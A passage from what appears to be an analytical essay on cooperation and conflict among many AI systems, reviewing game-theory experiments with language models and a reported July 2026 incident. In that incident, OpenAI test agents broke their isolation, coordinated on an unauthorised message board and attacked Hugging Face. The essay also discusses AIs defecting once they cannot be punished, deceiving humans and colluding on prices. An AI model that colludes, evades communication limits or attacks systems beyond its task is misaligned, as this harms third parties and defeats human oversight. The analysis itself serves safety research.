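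### From one agreement to thousands

N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred. If every pair needs its own agreement and each agreement has an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 4% with ten systems and more than 99% with a hundred. Not every pair will have something to fight over, and copies with the same goals may need no agreement. But each time a developer releases a stronger system, the balance of power may shift in many pairs at once.

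A joint treaty could replace these separate deals with one set of rules. A hundred members inspecting each other would still need 9,900 checks to verify compliance, while a common inspector would need only 100. But all the members would have to trust that inspector, and anyone who corrupted it could hide a violation from everyone.

Bargaining among three or more players also has a problem that two players do not face, because some players can team up against the others. Suppose three equal players divide $100, and any two can seize everything from the third at a cost of $10 each. The pair would have $80 left after paying for the war. However the three divide the money, the two with the smallest shares have at most $66.67 between them, so at least one pair can always gain by attacking. A division can be safe from every pair only if war costs each attacker at least $16.67.

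Attackers may still hesitate if they expect their ally to turn on them next. Baliga and Sjöström cite a 2006 model by Jordan in which wealth brings power and war costs nothing. Peace among short-sighted players can last only if one or two powers dominate, but when players look further ahead, many arrangements with several powers can be stable. More capable AIs might therefore keep peace among many powers where less far-sighted ones could not, although Jordan's players can see everyone's strength and real AIs might not.

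Humans could benefit from such a peace if the treaty covered them too. An AI willing to deceive humans might still keep its promises to them if other AIs could detect the deception and would act against it. Those AIs would have reason to act only if they lost something when humans were cheated, or if they treated any broken promise as a warning about their own agreements. If they gained from the deception instead, being able to verify each other would help them share the proceeds.

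## What experiments and incidents with current AI systems show

To see what current AI systems do, researchers have had language models play public-goods games, prisoner's dilemmas and other standard games. The payoffs are usually numbers in a prompt, so a model loses nothing it needs by playing badly. The models' training text also discusses these games at length, so a model may repeat a textbook answer instead of responding to its situation. None of the models is superintelligent. Comparing weaker models with stronger ones can suggest how behaviour changes as models improve, but the trend may not continue past human level.

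### Whether stronger models cooperate more

Early evidence suggested that more capable models cooperate better. In GovSim (2024), a simulation in which models share a limited resource, smaller models tended to use it up, as Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Their study and another from 2025 suggested the opposite. Both compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

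In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a public-goods game in groups of four, with a pool that doubled whatever they contributed. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games, while its reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. With reasoning, the count fell from 100 to 2 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 99 to 93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

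Prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps also cut its rate of cooperation, from 96% to 33%, so differences in training are probably not the only reason for o1's low figure. In a single round, defecting is not a mistake for a player that cares only about its own points. The results are more worrying for repeated games, where defection can leave everyone worse off. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but groups earned less the more o1 models they had. Comparing models only within a mixed group would therefore favor o1, even though groups made up entirely of GPT-4o models earn more.

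Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a pool that grew by a factor of 1.6. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens per round on average, and the other three non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6.

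However, one of these models, OpenAI's o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its payoff fell from 43.7 tokens per round to 41.5 and then 37.0, which is less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains much of this loss. Each punishment cost the punisher one token and its target three, and o3-mini used more punishment relative to rewards at the higher settings.

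Some newer models cooperate less than their predecessors, and others cooperate more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In games such as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation fell from 50% to 6% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% to 57% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. If newer models are generally more capable, greater capability alone cannot explain both changes.

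Extended reasoning made little difference to cooperation rates in two direct comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without.

Affonso also found that Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more than the Haiku models, and suggested that cooperation may grow with capability. But the comparison is unreliable because the larger models faced only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition, while the Haiku models also played against other language models. A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative if its partners cooperate more.

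Claude Opus 4.6, one such model, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their cooperation averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Models without reasoning also favoured generous partners, but generally by less. Reasoning may therefore make models more responsive to how others treat them, which would help cooperators keep cooperating but make cooperation harder to start with anyone else.

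### When punishment is no longer possible

Models differ most when a game is about to end. Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, so a player maximizing only its own points would defect in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth and last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round.

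Affonso suggests that Anthropic's larger models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the end. The ending may have affected Opus's choices even less than the 57% figure indicates. Opus would cooperate in 57% of final rounds if it responded to its partners as it did in the rest of the game and about 59% of them had just cooperated.

A decisive first strike is like the last round of a repeated game, because the victim cannot retaliate. A developer that watched only the first nine rounds would have seen Gemini 3 Pro cooperate most of the time, with no sign that it would defect in the tenth. Similarly, an AGI's good behaviour while humans can punish it may be weak evidence of how it will behave when they cannot. But a model that defects to gain points in the last round of a game would not necessarily attack anyone when the harm was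 real.

A high rate of cooperation also doesn't show whether a model is responding to its incentives or following a habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) offers a way to tell the two apart, using a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It varies the risk of that loss, includes actions that are never worth choosing, and compares each model's choices with the best reply to partners whose strategies are fixed. A habit of cooperating could be useful between AIs that trust each other, but it would also make them easy to exploit.

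### When capable models fail to help

Some AI agents fail to cooperate even when they have little to gain by refusing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) had ten agents work for 20 rounds on tasks that required them to share information, with no penalty for sharing it. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of what perfect play would achieve, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. GPT-5-mini correctly identified when to submit its work but often withheld information from others. Since sharing carried no penalty, a correct calculation of self-interest cannot explain these results.

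Across the eight models in the study, capability and cooperation were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.16). This is only weak evidence that capability does not matter, because with eight models a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

A model that understands a shared resource will not necessarily preserve it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compared how well eleven models answered questions about a shared resource with how long the resource lasted when they managed it. GPT-4o and o3 did well on both. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini answered several kinds of question almost perfectly but did less well at sustaining the resource.

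Small differences in training may affect how much AI systems cooperate more than large differences in ability do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed models in a network where each repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its neighbours. Levels of cooperation varied widely between model families, and also between closely related versions of a model whose alignment training had been altered. A finding about one model may therefore not hold for its next version.

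### What happens in larger groups

Most of these experiments used groups of two to ten agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used up to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three 20-round games and then turn the strategies into code. Half the prompts were for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. Because the programs could play without further calls to the model, large groups took little compute to run.

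The three games were a public-goods game, a collective-risk game in which at least half the players had to contribute to avert a disaster, and a game in which players drew on a shared resource that regrew unless they took too much. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They could not communicate or tell who had defected.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users. Each user chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users who earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on how many agents played together. In the table, 0% welfare is the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% is the highest.

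| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The population stayed at 512, so the decline came from having more players in each game, as in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations. In the public-goods game, this is again partly because contributors in larger groups get back less of what they give.

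Small groups also let cooperators benefit from meeting each other. If half the users are group-minded and groups form at random, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only group-minded users. Those users do well, so others may copy them. A group of 64 would almost never contain only group-minded users, so selfish users in groups that large nearly always have someone to exploit.

When every strategy was group-minded, Claude's and GPT's strategies kept welfare high in the shared-resource game at every group size. With Gemini's strategies, welfare reached only 50% in groups of 64, although they did well in groups of four even when some were selfish. A developer could therefore test a model in small groups and miss a serious problem in large ones.

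The simulation gives reason to worry about one kind of large group, but it doesn't predict how all large groups will behave. Real agents can often communicate, identify each other and change their strategies, and users may not switch models whenever someone else earns more. All three models were also small and inexpensive, so the study shows little about how group size would affect the most capable systems.

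Kundu and colleagues found that adding agents can reduce cooperation even when models believe the others are similar to them. With more than one other agent in the game, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating, however similar the agents were said to be. DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and only Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%. Telling agents that they are alike may therefore be a poor substitute for identifying and punishing defectors.

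### Whether reasoning leads to an equilibrium

The models in these studies often fail to play any equilibrium of the game. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that, under certain conditions, reasoning agents can approach an equilibrium through repeated play without special training.

Each agent starts with a list of strategies the others might be using, and revises the probability of each as it sees what they do. It then picks one strategy at random, according to those probabilities, and plays the best reply to it. Kang thinks this describes language models better than the usual assumption that players always choose the best action, because models generate text partly at random.

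Picking a single strategy costs little once an agent is fairly sure what the others are doing. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the strategies on the list have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible, given its beliefs, by at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

With two candidates at 90% and 10%, the maximum shortfall is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

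The main version of the theorem has these conditions:

- The players know their own payoffs, see every action and play the same game forever.
- Each agent's list includes the strategies that the others are really using, and experience eventually rules out any that would call for a different reply.
- At least one player has an action that earns it as much, when the others reply in their own interest, as it could secure if they were trying to punish it.

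The last condition excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. The baseline game meets it because a side that attacks gets 1000 when the other side makes its best reply, and 1000 is also the lowest payoff the other side can force on it.

Under these conditions, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays close. But permanent war is an equilibrium of the repeated baseline game, so the theorem does not predict peace. It also sets no limit on how long learning takes, and it does not cover a first strike that removes a player, because the same game could not continue afterward.

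The theorem allows any number of players, but its conditions may be harder to meet in a large group. If each player could be using any of ten strategies, an agent with one opponent must consider ten possibilities, while an agent with nine opponents must consider a billion combinations. More capable agents could consider more possibilities, but they might also use more complicated strategies that others would have to consider.

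Kang tested the idea with pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games that each lasted at least 200 rounds. Some pairs chose their next action directly. Others predicted their partner's next move and responded to it, and the rest inferred their partner's strategy and compared the long-run results of different plans. When the agents knew the payoffs, the pairs that predicted their partner's move or inferred its strategy always reached some equilibrium late in the game. Those that chose directly did the same in four of the games, but never reached one in the fifth, between a seller and a buyer. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, mutual defection counted as an equilibrium.

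When Kang counted only one cooperative pattern as success, the agents that planned ahead followed it at least 99.5% of the time and the others never did. But the prompt had described that pattern and told the agents to expect it from their partner. A procedure also simulated the results of each candidate strategy for the planners. When agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy experience, the planners' success rate fell to between 73% and 79%. Current models can therefore carry out a cooperative plan with enough support, but the test does not show that they would find one themselves.

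The difference between the methods may help explain why reasoning sometimes reduces cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that thinks only about the next move does best by defecting, while one that also considers later rounds may do better by cooperating.

### Why capability might not produce cooperation

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that making AI systems more capable will not make them cooperative. They call the dominant approach to AI "solipsistic" because developers train and test systems against a world that does not respond, using fixed text, reward models and benchmarks. After release, a system meets people, institutions and other AIs that adapt to it. The more it exploits past patterns, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner those patterns disappear.

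Trivedi and colleagues imagine restaurant-booking AIs that make fake reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand appears high. Each system does what its owner asked, yet tables stay empty while hundreds of people cannot get a meal. They define cooperation as the process by which many parties settle on a good equilibrium and avoid bad ones like this. They think greater capability could make the problem worse, because stronger systems exploit opportunities more effectively and change faster than laws and customs can.

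This argument challenges one of Kang's conditions more than his proof. His agents can learn to deal with others that adapt if the right way of adapting is on their list. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a system trained on a fixed record of the past would know how the world would respond to its release. Even if it did, it might settle on a bad equilibrium.

Their conclusion depends partly on how they define the system. In their most extreme case, a solipsistic superintelligence can predict everything except responses to its own deployment. A real superintelligence might learn to predict those too, especially if developers trained it with partners that adapt, as Trivedi and colleagues recommend. But better predictions could also make it better at exploiting people, so they would not ensure cooperation.

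AIs can also settle on an equilibrium that benefits their owners at other people's expense. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating. Kang notes that real-world use of such algorithms has been associated with higher profit margins in concentrated markets. Kang also notes that language models have produced similar results in experiments, depending on how they could communicate and how the prompt was worded. Buyers pay more when sellers cooperate to keep prices high, so more cooperation between AIs would not always benefit humans.

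### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the test had involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

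METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them. Because the agents faced the same kind of problem, they had a reason to share what they learned, even without loyalty to each other or a lasting plan against humans. If agents are counted by their goals, as Arbel and colleagues suggest, the attackers may have acted much like one player while they shared that aim. The incident does not show whether they would have stayed united if one agent could have gained at another's expense.

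The attack weakens one part of Drexler's case that many AI systems can be used safely, because it shows that restrictions on communication can fail. Communication also changes the earlier calculations about independent systems and exact copies, because a few agents that are willing to attack can persuade or help others to join them, even if most would have done nothing on their own.

About 500 agents did not join, so agents from the same developer did not all act alike. Some may have refused, while others may have missed the messages or been busy. If many refused, differences between similar agents could offer some protection. But Drexler's argument requires agents to expose a plot as well as stay out of it.

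According to OpenAI's technical report and later press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. Nothing the other 500 agents did led OpenAI to stop the attack in time. To provide real protection, agents that abstain would need a reliable way to raise an alarm and humans who would act on it quickly.

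The incident had higher stakes than any of the games, but it was not a controlled experiment. Nobody ran the same test with 12 agents, or with 1,200 weaker ones, so the incident cannot show how much of the danger came from the number of agents and how much from their capability.
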